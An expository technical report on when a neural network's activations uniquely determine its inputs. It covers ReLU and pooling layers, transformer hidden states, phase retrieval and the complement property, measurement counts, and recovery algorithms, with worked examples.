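# When hidden activations uniquely determine a model's inputs

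## Activations, inputs and what it means for one to determine the other

A neural network is a function made up of many simple steps. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, represented as numbers. Each step computes new numbers from those it receives, and the last step produces the output. The numbers computed between the input and the output are the network's *activations*. "Activation" can mean either one of these numbers or the whole vector that a step computes for a given input.

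Inversion means recovering the input that produced a given activation. Whether this is possible matters for privacy. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, point out that some systems run a model's first layers on the user's device and send only the activations to a server, that others store the activations of sensitive documents for later use, and that people usually assume such vectors are unreadable. If an activation determines its input, and someone can recover that input with a feasible amount of computation, then storing the activation amounts to storing the input. The question also matters for interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent, because if two inputs produce the same activation, nobody can tell from the activation which one the model received.

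### Layers, pooling and hidden states

Most networks consist of layers. In a typical layer, unit *i* computes a weighted sum ⟨x, φᵢ⟩ of the entries of the input vector x, where φᵢ is the unit's list of weights, and subtracts a constant αᵢ, called the bias. It then applies a nonlinearity ρ, a fixed function of one number, to give the activation ρ(⟨x, φᵢ⟩ − αᵢ). Without the nonlinearity, several layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because the weighted sums form a linear map and a chain of linear maps is itself linear. A very common choice of ρ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a ReLU unit with weights (1, −2) and bias 1 turns the input (5, 1) into 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, and turns (1, 1) into 0 because 1 − 2 − 1 is negative.

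Networks for images often add *pooling*, which replaces a group of activations with one summary number. *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations* (Bruna, Szlam and LeCun, 2013) treats the usual kinds as one family, in which a pool that holds x₁, …, x_L outputs (|x₁|ᵖ + … + |x_L|ᵖ)^(1/p). For p = 1 with nonnegative entries, this is the sum, which differs from the average only by a constant factor. For p = 2 it is the ordinary length of the vector, and as p grows without limit it becomes the largest absolute value, which is max pooling. A pool that holds 3 and 4 outputs 7 for p = 1, 5 for p = 2 and 4 for max pooling. A pool that holds 4 and 3 gives the same outputs. Pooling ignores the order so that the output stays the same when a feature shifts slightly, though this loses some resolution.

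Most language models use the transformer, the standard architecture according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). The software first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token and, in one common design, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position (*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). Each layer then adds two updates to the vector at every position (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). One comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the other from a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The vector at one position after one layer is a *hidden state*. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the last position to compute the probability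 that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

In the models at issue here attention looks only to the left, so the hidden state at position 5 depends on tokens 1 to 5 and on nothing later. Only the final position has the whole prompt behind it. An *embedding*, finally, is a single vector of fixed length that stands for an entire text or image; search engines compare embeddings to find similar documents. (Many authors also use the word for the vector that the model looks up for one token.)

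### Collision, preimage, injective, inverse

A layer with two ReLU units and no bias is enough to illustrate the four terms that the rest of this report depends on. The layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)).

- A *collision* is a pair of different inputs with the same activation: (2, −1) and (2, −5) both give (2, 0).
- The *preimage* of an activation is the set of all inputs that produce it: the preimage of (2, 0) is every pair (2, t) with t ≤ 0, while that of (2, 3) is the single pair (2, 3).
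- A function is *injective* on a set of inputs if the set contains no collision: this layer is injective on pairs of positive numbers and fails to be on all real pairs.
- An *inverse* takes each activation back to the one input that produced it, and it exists exactly where the function is injective: for the map t ↦ 2t + 1 the inverse sends 7 to 3.

Searching for collisions can prove injectivity only if the set of inputs is small enough to try them all. Otherwise, an untested pair of inputs could still collide, and one collision is enough to disprove injectivity.

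### Three questions that are easy to run together

Asking whether a network is "invertible" can mean asking whether only one input fits the activation, whether the input can still be recovered after a little noise is added, or whether the computation is feasible. Grohs, Koppensteiner and Rathmair (2019), in *Phase Retrieval*, take the first two questions from Jacques Hadamard's classical conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, is unique, and depends continuously on the data. Existence seldom matters here, because some real input did produce the activation. Hadamard's conditions don't include feasibility, which is the condition that arguments about privacy most often need.

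A map can have a unique inverse that is sensitive to error. The map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂/1000) sends different inputs to different outputs, and multiplying the second output by 1000 recovers x₂. But an error of 0.001 in that output shifts the recovered x₂ by 1. The usual measure of stability is the lower Lipschitz bound, the smallest ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. Here it is 0.001, and a larger value would mean a more stable inversion.

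Activations can determine an input without making it easy to compute. Suppose the input is a vector of three numbers, and an observer sees the absolute value of each number and of their sum. For x = (3, 5, −9), the observer sees 3, 5, 9 and 1. If we treat x and −x as the same, there are four possible sign patterns, and their sums have absolute values 17, 11, 7 and 1. Only the last matches the observed sum, so the four observed values determine x up to an overall sign. This works for nearly every vector. It fails when some of the entries cancel each other. For example, (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 2) both give 1, 1, 2 and 2.

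With three entries the search is easy, but with a hundred there are 2⁹⁹ sign patterns, about 6 × 10²⁹. In *Phase retrieval from very few measurements*, Fickus, Mixon and colleagues (2013) proved that deciding whether any vector of M unknowns fits M + 1 absolute values of this kind is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the data. Their proof turns the subset-sum problem (deciding whether some subset of given integers adds up to a given total) into a choice of signs.

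A little more data makes the vector easy to recover. Suppose the observer sees |x₁|, |x₂|, |x₃|, |x₁ + x₂| and |x₁ + x₃|, which for the same vector are 3, 5, 9, 8 and 6. Set x₁ = 3. Squaring then gives x₂ = (8² − 3² − 5²)/(2 · 3) = 5 and x₃ = (6² − 3² − 9²)/(2 · 3) = −9. Fickus and colleagues give this method for any M. It uses 2M − 1 absolute values and works whenever x₁ is not zero. Almost every vector has a unique answer in both schemes, but finding it is intractable in the worst case in the earlier scheme and takes one line of arithmetic per entry in this one.

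Whether measurements determine an input is a separate question from how hard it is to find an input that fits them. In *Signal recovery in the polychromatic computed tomography model*, Chen and Pananjady (2026) consider an X-ray scanner that must work out the density of several materials at every point of a body. With a single wavelength, the measurements never determine the densities, yet an efficient algorithm can find densities that fit. With two or more wavelengths, they construct a set of measurements that determines the unknown signals with probability one, but they also prove that for arbitrary sets of measurements, deciding whether anything fits is NP-hard. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) proves a similar result for ReLU networks: for a network with four layers and two output numbers, deciding whether some real input yields a given output is NP-complete.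 Both hardness results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be far easier to invert.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain assumptions, every prompt produces a different last hidden state. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct 512-token texts from that one vector. For a small transformer trained on next-token prediction, the decoders got about 5 percent of the tokens right, barely more than the 4.67 percent for an untrained network. These findings are compatible because the theorem concerns whether two prompts ever share a vector, while Badger measured how much of the text a decoder could learn to recover from the vector with limited compute. Badger separates three senses of "invertible": one-to-one and onto, one-to-one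 on a finite collection of inputs, and invertible by a method that can feasibly be found, which Badger takes to mean within roughly 96 hours on one V100 graphics processor. A model can be invertible in the second sense but not in the other two.

### Four choices to fix before testing

None of the three questions has an answer until the person asking has settled four matters.

Whether activations determine the input depends on which inputs are allowed. For example, the map (a, b) ↦ a + 10b has infinitely many collisions on pairs of real numbers, since (10, 0) and (0, 1) both give 10, but it has none on pairs of digits from 0 to 9, because b and a are then the tens and units digits of the output. A transformer's prompts are finite sequences from a finite vocabulary, so the prompts up to a given length form a finite set. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) calls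 this point crucial. The set can still be very large, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens. Much confusion about transformers came from overlooking this restriction on inputs. Some components, including normalization, map different real vectors to the same output, and for a while many people inferred that the whole model must lose information about the prompt. That doesn't follow, because those collisions may not involve any vectors that prompts produce. For images, the allowed set is harder to choose because "natural images" has no exact definition, and a network may collide on vectors that look like static while keeping all real photographs distinct.

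The observer may see one hidden state, the hidden states at all positions, a single embedding, or only the output probabilities. Extra observations never make a uniquely determined input ambiguous, and they can greatly reduce the computation needed to recover it. The algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues use to reconstruct prompts takes the hidden states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last one alone to future work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of their theorem from hidden states to output distributions, under the same assumptions.

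Whether activations determine an input depends on which inputs count as the same. Absolute values of linear measurements never distinguish x from −x, so it makes sense to treat the two as one input and measure distance as the smaller of ‖x − y‖ and ‖x + y‖. The absolute value of a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, also stays the same when the signal shifts or reverses. One may regard those ambiguities as harmless too, but not every ambiguity should be dismissed. *Phase Retrieval with Application to Optical Imaging* (Shechtman, Eldar and colleagues, 2014) shows that (1, 0, −2, 0, −2) and (1 − √3, 0, 1, 0, 1 + √3) have identical Fourier magnitudes, although neither is a shift, reversal or sign change of the other. For text, one must decide whether a paraphrase counts as recovery or only the exact tokens do.

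The last choice is numerical precision, because theorems usually assume exact real numbers, while computers round. Von Strauss compared the last-token hidden states of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models over large samples of prompts and found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but a small number after rounding them to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues also tested at 4 bits and found no collisions, but they had rounded the weights rather than the activations. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different network whose activations can still take finely spaced values, whereas rounding the activations can make nearby values identical, just as 0.26 and 0.31 both become 0.3 when rounded to one decimal place. A test also needs a threshold below which two vectors count as equal, which Nikolaou and colleagues set at 10⁻⁶.

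The theorem depends on four choices: the inputs are all token sequences up to the model's maximum length, the observer sees the final hidden state at the last position, only identical sequences count as the same, and the arithmetic is exact. A rounded embedding of a photograph differs on all four, so showing that it determines the photograph would require a different argument.

### Why phase retrieval is the model problem

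*Phase retrieval* means recovering a vector, up to an overall sign or phase, from the absolute values of linear measurements. Grohs and colleagues recount that it became a practical problem in crystallography after Max von Laue discovered in 1912 that crystals diffract X-rays, because the diffraction pattern gives the magnitude of the structure's Fourier transform but not its phase. Optical imaging has the same problem because light oscillates about 10¹⁵ times a second, too fast for any electronic detector to follow. Shechtman and colleagues trace the idea of computing the missing phase to a suggestion by David Sayre in 1952 and to algorithms that James Fienup published in 1978.

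*Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (Freeman and Haider, 2025) connects neural networks to phase retrieval and to recording devices that clip loud signals by writing all three in the same form. Each takes linear measurements, then applies a single lossy function to every coordinate. The absolute value, used in phase retrieval, merges t with −t. ReLU loses more information about negative numbers, since it maps them all to zero. Neither function can be inverted one coordinate at a time.

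Redundant coordinates can restore the lost information. For example, (2, 3) and (2, −3) both give |x₁| = 2 and |x₂| = 3, but a third measurement, |x₁ + x₂|, is 5 for the first and 1 for the second. With ReLUs, adding a second unit with the opposite weight recovers t, including its sign, because max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t. Extra measurements don't always help, since a hundred copies of |x₁| give no information about x₂. For real vectors, the complement property is an exact criterion for which collections of absolute values suffice.

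Recovering the input is harder after an absolute value than after a ReLU. A positive ReLU output equals the unit's weighted sum, so anyone who sees the layer's output can pick out the active units and, if there are enough of them, solve ordinary linear equations for the input. After an absolute value, every nonzero measurement has an unknown sign, and the signs have to be found jointly, which gives rise to the hard cases of Fickus and colleagues. Pooling resembles phase retrieval in this respect. Bruna and colleagues treat a pool's output as a generalized absolute value and the direction of the vector inside the pool as a generalized phase. If the output is 5, the pool may have held (3, 4), (4, 3), (−5, 0) or any other point on the circle of radius 5, and only other pools that measure the same input differently can determine which.

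## Checking whether absolute values determine a vector

Suppose an observer knows N measurement vectors φ₁, …, φ_N in n-dimensional real space and sees the absolute values |⟨x, φ₁⟩|, …, |⟨x, φ_N⟩| for an unknown real vector x. These values determine x up to sign if only x and −x produce them. Many authors square the values first, which doesn't affect uniqueness.

The test depends on whether groups of vectors span the space. A group spans the space if every point is a weighted sum of its members. It fails to span exactly when some nonzero vector is orthogonal to every member, meaning its inner product with each is zero. The measurement vectors have the *complement property* if, however one splits them into two parts, at least one part spans the space. One part may be empty, so the full collection must span the space, which makes it a *frame*.

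The absolute values determine every real vector up to sign if and only if the measurement vectors have the complement property. *Saving phase* (Bandeira, Cahill and colleagues, 2013) credits this theorem to Balan, Casazza and Edidin (2006).

### The proof

Suppose first that the property fails, so neither part of some split spans. Then there is a nonzero vector u orthogonal to everything in the first part and a nonzero vector v orthogonal to everything in the second. If φ is in the first part, ⟨u + v, φ⟩ = ⟨v, φ⟩ and ⟨u − v, φ⟩ = −⟨v, φ⟩. If φ is in the second part, both inner products equal ⟨u, φ⟩. So the inner products of u + v and u − v with every φ have the same absolute value. The two vectors are different because v is not zero, and they are not negatives of each other because u is not zero, so the absolute values do not determine a vector up to sign.

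Now suppose that x ≠ ±y but |⟨x, φ⟩| = |⟨y, φ⟩| for every φ. Since ⟨x, φ⟩ and ⟨y, φ⟩ are real, they are either equal or opposite for each φ. We can split the vectors φ into two parts, the first containing every φ for which they are opposite and the second containing the rest. Then x + y is orthogonal to every vector in the first part, and x − y is orthogonal to every vector in the second. Both x + y and x − y are nonzero, so neither part spans the space, and the complement property fails.

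The proof also shows how to find collisions, since every failing split yields one. All collisions arise this way, with u = (x + y)/2 and v = (x − y)/2.

### The plane by hand

In the plane, the measurement vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the observer |x₁| and |x₂|. If they are split into two parts with one vector each, neither part spans the plane. The vector u = (0, 1) is orthogonal to (1, 0), and v = (1, 0) is orthogonal to (0, 1). Then u + v = (1, 1) and u − v = (−1, 1) both give the absolute values 1 and 1, although they are not equal up to sign.

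Adding the measurement vector (1, 1) separates the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), since |x₁ + x₂| is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. It also separates every other such pair, because any split of the three measurement vectors puts at least two in the same part, and any two of them span the plane.

The values a = |x₁|, b = |x₂| and c = |x₁ + x₂| determine the relative sign of x₁ and x₂. Since c² = a² + b² + 2x₁x₂, the product x₁x₂ is (c² − a² − b²)/2. The coordinates have the same sign if this product is positive and opposite signs if it is negative. If it is zero, at least one coordinate is zero and there is no relative sign to find. For a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, the product is −6, so x is (2, −3) or (−2, 3).

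### Running the test on a larger collection

For a larger collection, one can compute the rank of each part of every split, which is the dimension of the space that part spans. If both parts of a split have rank below n, solving two systems of linear equations gives u and v, and measuring u + v and u − v confirms the collision.

The two schemes for three unknowns from the previous section both fail this test. The first used |x₁|, |x₂|, |x₃| and |x₁ + x₂ + x₃|. If the first two measurement vectors form one part and the last two form the other, then u = (0, 0, 2) is orthogonal to the first part and v = (1, −1, 0) is orthogonal to the second. Their sum and difference, (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 2), are the collision given in that section. The second scheme used |x₁|, |x₂|, |x₃|, |x₁ + x₂| and |x₁ + x₃|, and it recovered x by arithmetic whenever x₁ was not zero. The vectors for x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂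 span only a plane, as do the vectors for x₃ and x₁ + x₃. This split gives u = (0, 0, 1) and v = (0, 1, 0), so (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1) collide, and both have x₁ = 0.

Random trials would almost certainly miss this second collision, because a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has x₁ = 0 with probability zero. The test of splits finds the collision because it examines the measurement vectors rather than a sample of inputs.

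Checking every split is slow for large collections, because N vectors have 2^(N−1) splits, about half a million for N = 20. If the whole collection spans the space, it is enough to take each set of n − 1 independent measurement vectors, set aside every vector in the hyperplane they span, and check whether the rest span the space. For N = 20 and n = 5, this takes at most 4,845 checks. This method also becomes too slow when n is large, so for a layer with hundreds of inputs one usually has to rely on a general result about the number and type of measurement vectors. Rounding causes another difficulty, because one part of a split can span the space in exact arithmetic while lying very close to a hyperplane. The collection then passes the test, but recovery is sensitive to noise. A numerical version of the test's condition, called the strong complement property, measures this sensitivity.

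### How many measurements are enough

At least 2n − 1 vectors are needed in n real dimensions. Any smaller set can be split into two parts of at most n − 1 vectors each, and neither part can span the space. With exactly 2n − 1 vectors, the complement property holds if and only if every n of them span, a condition called *full spark*. If they have full spark, one part of any split contains at least n vectors and therefore spans. If some n of them don't span, the remaining n − 1 can't either, so this split violates the complement property.

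Full spark is easy to arrange. The vectors (1, t, t², …, tⁿ⁻¹) for 2n − 1 different values of t have it, because the entries of a nonzero vector orthogonal to n of them would be the coefficients of a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n − 1 with n roots, which is impossible. Random choices also work. Ohlsson and Eldar (2013), in *On Conditions for Uniqueness in Sparse Phase Retrieval*, note that 2n − 1 independent Gaussian vectors have the complement property with probability 1. More generally, 2n − 1 *generic* vectors suffice, meaning that the exceptions all satisfy certain polynomial equations, so a continuous distribution produces them with probability zero.

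Trained weights need not be generic. Weights that are exactly zero or shared by several units satisfy polynomial equations of this kind. The five-measurement scheme above has the required number of vectors for n = 3 but fails because of its zeros.

Allowing rare exceptions greatly reduces the number of measurements needed. To determine almost every real vector, n + 1 measurements are enough, but n are not. The four-measurement scheme for three unknowns is an example.

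### Why complex vectors are harder

Complex numbers arise in Fourier transforms and some kinds of pooling. For example, a pool of two units with p = 2 outputs √(a² + b²), the absolute value of the complex number a + bi. Taking the absolute value of a complex number removes its angle, where for a real number it would remove the sign, so x and ωx give the same absolute values for every complex number ω with |ω| = 1. The absolute values can therefore determine x only up to such a factor, called a global phase.

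The measurement vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) also have the complement property in two complex dimensions, but Bandeira and colleagues point out that they don't determine a vector up to phase there. The vectors (1, i) and (1, −i) both give the absolute values 1, 1 and √2, and neither is a multiple of the other. Real measurement vectors never distinguish a vector from its complex conjugate. Adding (1, i) as a fourth measurement vector solves the problem in this case. The first two measurements give the lengths of the coordinates x₁ and x₂, and |x₁ + x₂| then gives the real part of x₁ times the conjugate of x₂, which is the product of those lengths and the cosine of the angle between the coordinates. That was enough in the real case, where only the relative sign was unknown. In the complex case, the fourth measurement gives the imaginary part and therefore the sine, which determines the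 angle together with the cosine.

The second half of the proof fails for complex vectors. It sorts the measurements into two groups, which works because real numbers with equal absolute values are either equal or opposite. Complex numbers with equal absolute values can differ by any angle, and the angle may change from one measurement to the next. In *Nonlinear Determination and Phase Retrieval Under Unimodular Constraints*, Liehr and Szczepanski (2026) show how the difficulty depends on the set of possible unknown factors. If each measurement is known up to one of two fixed factors, the complement property remains an exact test even for complex vectors, and the minimum number of measurements is 2n − 1. With three or more factors, but only countably many, the minimum is 2n. If the factors include an arc of the unit circle, however short, the problem is equivalent to full complex phase retrieval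 and the minimum rises to nearly 4n.

The complement property is also necessary for complex vectors, as the 2006 paper claimed, but the paper's argument had a gap. It relied on the first half of the proof, in which u + v and u − v collide. Bandeira and colleagues noticed that this argument rules out only u + v = ±(u − v). If v = iu, for example, then u + v = i(u − v), so the two vectors are the same up to global phase and don't collide. They gave a longer proof of the claim, and Grohs and colleagues give a shorter repair. Suppose u + v = c(u − v) for some c with |c| = 1. Then c can't be −1, because u is not zero, so v is a multiple of u. That makes v orthogonal to both parts of the split, so all its measurements are zero and it collides with the zero vector. The example of (1, i) and (1, −i) shows that the complement property isn't sufficient for complex vectors.

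An exact test for complex vectors replaces x by the matrix xx*, whose entry in row j and column k is xⱼ times the conjugate of xₖ. This matrix determines x up to global phase, and each squared measurement |⟨x, φ⟩|² = φ*(xx*)φ is a linear function of it. If x and y give the same measurements but differ by more than a global phase, then Q = xx* − yy* is a nonzero matrix with φ*Qφ = 0 for every measurement vector φ. Q is also Hermitian, meaning it equals its own conjugate transpose, and has rank 1 or 2. Bandeira and colleagues proved that the measurements determine every vector up to global phase exactly when no nonzero Hermitian matrix Q of rank 1 or 2 satisfies φ*Qφ = 0 for every φ. Unlike the complement property, this condition doesn't reduce to a finite list of splits.

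### Why the complex count depends on the dimension

The Hermitian matrices of rank at most 2 form a set with 4n − 4 real dimensions, and each measurement imposes one linear equation. This led Bandeira and colleagues to conjecture that 4n − 4 generic measurements suffice and that fewer never do. Many researchers had earlier believed that 3n − 2 were enough. In *An algebraic characterization of injectivity in phase retrieval* (2013), Conca, Edidin and colleagues proved that 4n − 4 generic measurements suffice in every dimension. They also proved that fewer never suffice when n is one more than a power of two (n = 2, 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on).

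In other dimensions, counting equations isn't enough to tell whether absolute values determine a vector, because some of the equations' solutions may be complex rather than real. For example, the cone x² + y² = z² and the plane z = 0 meet only at the origin in real coordinates, although one would expect two two-dimensional surfaces to meet in a line. With complex coordinates, they also meet at (1, i, 0).

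For n = 3, a real solution must exist. Seven measurements leave at least a two-dimensional space of Hermitian matrices satisfying the equations. If A and B are independent matrices in this space, then A cos t + B sin t goes from A to −A as t goes from 0 to π. In three dimensions, the determinant of −A is minus that of A, so the determinant of A cos t + B sin t must be zero for some t. This gives a nonzero matrix of rank at most 2, and hence a collision.

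The conjecture is false for n = 4. In *A small frame and a certificate of its injectivity*, Vinzant (2015) used random search to find eleven vectors, one fewer than the conjectured minimum, that determine every vector in four complex dimensions. The first four are the coordinate vectors, and the others have small integer real and imaginary parts. Vinzant used computer algebra to eliminate all but two of the sixteen real unknowns in Q, then checked that the remaining polynomial has no nonzero real solution. Up to scaling, the equations have twenty rank-2 solutions, which form ten conjugate pairs, and none is Hermitian. Any eleven vectors close enough to these also work, so eleven random vectors succeed with positive probability.

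In *Phase Retrieval in ℂ⁴ Requires Exactly Eleven Measurements*, Huang and Kim (2026) used a topological argument to prove that ten vectors are never enough in four dimensions. The exact minimum is unknown for general n. For n = 6, the known bounds leave 18, 19 and 20 as possibilities.

Vinzant's example becomes less typical as the dimension grows. *Resolution of Vinzant's Conjecture on Phase Retrieval Injectivity* (Li, 2026) proves that 4n − 5 random Gaussian vectors fail with positive probability in every dimension, and that their chance of success is at most a constant divided by n. AI systems produced both proofs from Li's prompts without mathematical input. For complex measurements, 4n − 4 generic ones are therefore the safer choice unless a specific smaller set has been proved to work.

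The minimum number of measurements needed to determine almost every complex vector, up to phase, is exactly 2n. Xu (2026) showed in *The Minimum Number of Measurements for Almost-Everywhere Complex Phase Retrieval* that no set of 2n − 1 measurement vectors is enough. For n = 2, the complex vectors form a sphere if we ignore overall size and phase, and three squared measurements divided by their sum map that sphere into a plane. Almost every point of the plane comes from an even number of points on the sphere, as when a ball is pressed flat, so almost every vector shares its three measurements with another vector that differs by more than phase.

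| Vectors in n dimensions (n ≥ 2) | Minimum to determine every vector | Minimum to determine almost every vector |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2n − 1 | n + 1 |
| Complex | 4n − 4 if n is one more than a power of two; 11 if n = 4; otherwise at most 4n − 4 | 2n |

### Computing the vector

The oldest widely used method is alternating projections, which Gerchberg and Saxton introduced and Fienup extended. It starts with a guess at the missing signs or phases and attaches them to the observed absolute values. It then finds the vector whose measurements come closest to these numbers, takes the signs or phases of that vector's measurements as the new guess, and repeats. In optics, the method often also uses other known facts about the signal, such as a region outside which it is zero.

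Grohs and colleagues note that the method has been very successful in practice but isn't guaranteed to converge to the solution. It can get stuck in the plane example, where the observed values are 2, 3 and 1 and the solution is ±(2, −3). If the first guess makes all three signs positive, the least-squares solution is (2/3, 5/3). Its measurements are 2/3, 5/3 and 7/3, which are all positive, so the guessed signs never change and the method stops at a vector that doesn't fit the data, even though the true solution is unique up to sign. Users can detect this by comparing the vector's measurements with the observed values, and can then restart from another guess.

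Candès, Strohmer and Voroninski avoided guessing signs by solving for the matrix X = xx*, on which the squared measurements depend linearly. A matrix has this form exactly when it is positive semidefinite (φ*Xφ is never negative) and has rank at most 1. The rank condition makes the problem hard, so they dropped it, leaving a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard algorithms solve without stopping at a false solution. In the plane example, the diagonal entries of X are 4 and 9, and the third measurement requires 4 + 9 + 2p = 1 for the off-diagonal entry p. So p = −6, the determinant is 36 − 36 = 0, and X has rank 1. Without the third measurement, every p from −6 to 6 gives a positive semidefinite matrix, but only p = −6 and p = 6 correspond to vectors.

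Dropping the rank condition can admit extra solutions, so uniqueness for vectors doesn't guarantee that the relaxed problem has a unique answer. Candès and colleagues proved that on the order of n log n random measurements suffice with high probability. The relaxation also replaces n unknowns with about n², a million when n is 1,000. Later methods work on x directly. Peng, Han and Huang (2025) note in *The Condition Number in Phase Retrieval from Intensity Measurements* that many of these methods also have guarantees of reaching the solution for Gaussian measurements. These guarantees don't automatically extend to a trained network, because training has adjusted its weights to the data.

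### What prior knowledge changes

Fewer measurements can suffice if we know that at most k of the n entries of x are nonzero. Ohlsson and Eldar proved that 4k − 1 can then be enough for real vectors, if that is less than 2n − 1. Two such vectors have nonzero entries in at most 2k positions between them. Deleting all other positions leaves an ordinary problem in 2k dimensions, for which 2(2k) − 1 = 4k − 1 generic measurements are enough. The complement property must hold for every choice of 2k positions, and Gaussian measurement vectors satisfy this with probability 1. For n = 1,000 and k = 5, the number of measurements needed falls from 1,999 to 19.

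The saving applies only to uniqueness. The observer still doesn't know which five entries are nonzero, and there are about 8 × 10¹² possible sets to search. The measurements also have to suit the prior. For the absolute values of a Fourier transform, Ohlsson and Eldar's guarantee requires the number of measurements to be a prime above 2(k² − k + 1). For k = 5 that bound is 42, so the smallest allowed number is 43. The guarantee also excludes some signals and doesn't distinguish a signal from its shifts or reversals.

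Other kinds of knowledge about x can remove the ambiguity. If every entry of x is nonnegative, as in many imaging problems, the n values |x₁|, …, |xₙ| are already the entries of x. The measurement vectors for these values still fail the complement property whenever n is at least 2. For n = 2, (1, 1) and (1, −1) give the same values, but this causes no ambiguity because (1, −1) isn't allowed. When the inputs are restricted, the complement property still guarantees uniqueness, but a split that fails it rules out uniqueness only if some choice of u and v makes both u + v and u − v allowed inputs, up to sign.

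## Checking whether a ReLU or pooling layer loses information

A layer of N ReLU units takes as input a vector x of n real numbers. Unit i outputs max(0, ⟨x, φᵢ⟩ − αᵢ), and it is *active* at x if ⟨x, φᵢ⟩ ≥ αᵢ.

A ReLU layer is injective on all real vectors if and only if, for every input, the weight vectors of the active units span the input space. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues proved this for layers without biases in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2021) and called such a set of active vectors a directed spanning set. Haider, Ehler and Balazs extended the theorem to any biases and to restricted sets of inputs in *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (2024). Layers with one-to-one nonlinearities don't need this test. For example, a layer with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, is injective whenever its weight vectors span the input space.

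The condition is necessary. If it fails at x, some nonzero vector r is orthogonal to every active weight vector, so moving from x to x + εr doesn't change the active outputs. The inactive units have weighted sums strictly below their biases, so for small enough nonzero ε they still output zero, and the layer gives the same output for both inputs.

To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose that x and y have the same outputs and that a unit is active at their midpoint. If the unit's output is positive, its weighted sum is the same for x and y. If its output is zero, neither sum exceeds the bias, but their average is at least the bias, so both sums equal it. In both cases, the unit's weight vector is orthogonal to x − y. Under the condition, the weight vectors of all units active at the midpoint span the space, so x = y.

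Checking a single input is much easier than checking the whole layer. If the weight vectors of the units with positive outputs at x span the input space, those units' linear equations have only one solution, so x is the only input with that output.

### How the test differs from the one for absolute values

Without biases, each input x splits the weight vectors into those with a positive sum at x and those with a negative sum (ignoring the rare inputs where some sum is zero). The positive ones are active at x and the negative ones at −x, so both parts must span. The complement property requires only one part of each split to span, but it applies to every split, including those that no input produces. Neither condition implies the other, as two examples in the plane show.

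The weight vectors (0, 1), (−√3/2, −1/2) and (√3/2, −1/2) are at 120 degrees to each other, and any two of them span the plane. Any split of the three into two groups puts at least two in the same group, so the absolute values of the weighted sums determine x up to sign. A ReLU layer with these weights still loses information. The sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5 at (0, 1) and about 1, −0.59 and −0.41 at (0.1, 1), so both inputs give the output (1, 0, 0). The same thing happens in every direction within 30 degrees of a weight vector, which covers half of all directions.

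Stacking the identity matrix on its negative gives the weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). With these weights, a ReLU layer is injective because each coordinate t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). An absolute-value layer outputs only |x₁| and |x₂|, each twice, so (1, 1) and (1, −1) give the same output. It loses the sign of t because it adds the two ReLU outputs, |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t).

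| | Absolute values | ReLU without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Which splits count | All of them | Those that some input produces |
| What must span | At least one part | Both parts |
| Fewest vectors in n dimensions | 2n − 1 | 2n |
| Three vectors at 120 degrees | Determine x up to sign | Collide |
| Identity and its negative | Collide | Determine x |

For absolute values, any 2n − 1 weight vectors with full spark are enough to determine the input up to sign. No number of ReLU units is enough by itself. For example, a thousand units whose weight vectors all point into the upper half-plane output only zeros at both (0, −1) and (0, −2), so the layer can't distinguish these inputs. Full spark still simplifies the ReLU test, because one then only has to check that at least n units are active at each input.

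For two-dimensional inputs, the test can be done by hand. Without biases, the active set changes only when the direction of x crosses a line perpendicular to a weight vector. N weight vectors therefore divide the plane into at most 2N sectors, and testing one direction in each is enough.

### Biases and restricted inputs

Lowering a bias keeps a unit active on more inputs, so it never makes a layer that passes the test fail. On the whole space, biases can't make a layer pass if it would fail without them, because they become negligible when the input is large. They can, however, make a layer fail that would otherwise pass. For example, the units max(0, t) and max(0, −t) determine t, but max(0, t − 1) and max(0, −t − 1) are both zero for every t between −1 and 1.

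Puthawala and colleagues offer a shortcut that deletes every unit with a positive bias and tests the remaining units as if their biases were zero. They state that the test is exact, but it is only sufficient. For example, the units max(0, t − 1) and max(0, 1 − t) together determine every real t. The second has a positive bias, and deleting it leaves t as the only weighted sum, which fails the test. A layer that fails the shortcut therefore still needs the full test.

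Biases help more when the inputs are bounded. Haider and colleagues return to the three vectors at 120 degrees and restrict the inputs to the unit disc. With every bias at −1/2, at least two units are active at each point of the disc, so the layer is injective there. For example, (0, 0.9) now gives (1.4, 0.05, 0.05), while (0.1, 0.9) gives about (1.4, 0, 0.14). With biases of −1, every unit with a weight vector of length 1 is active on the whole disc, and the layer is a linear map plus a constant.

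Restricting the inputs can also make biases unnecessary, as it does for the layer max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂) on pairs of positive numbers. This matters for later layers, whose inputs are often the nonnegative outputs of an earlier ReLU layer.

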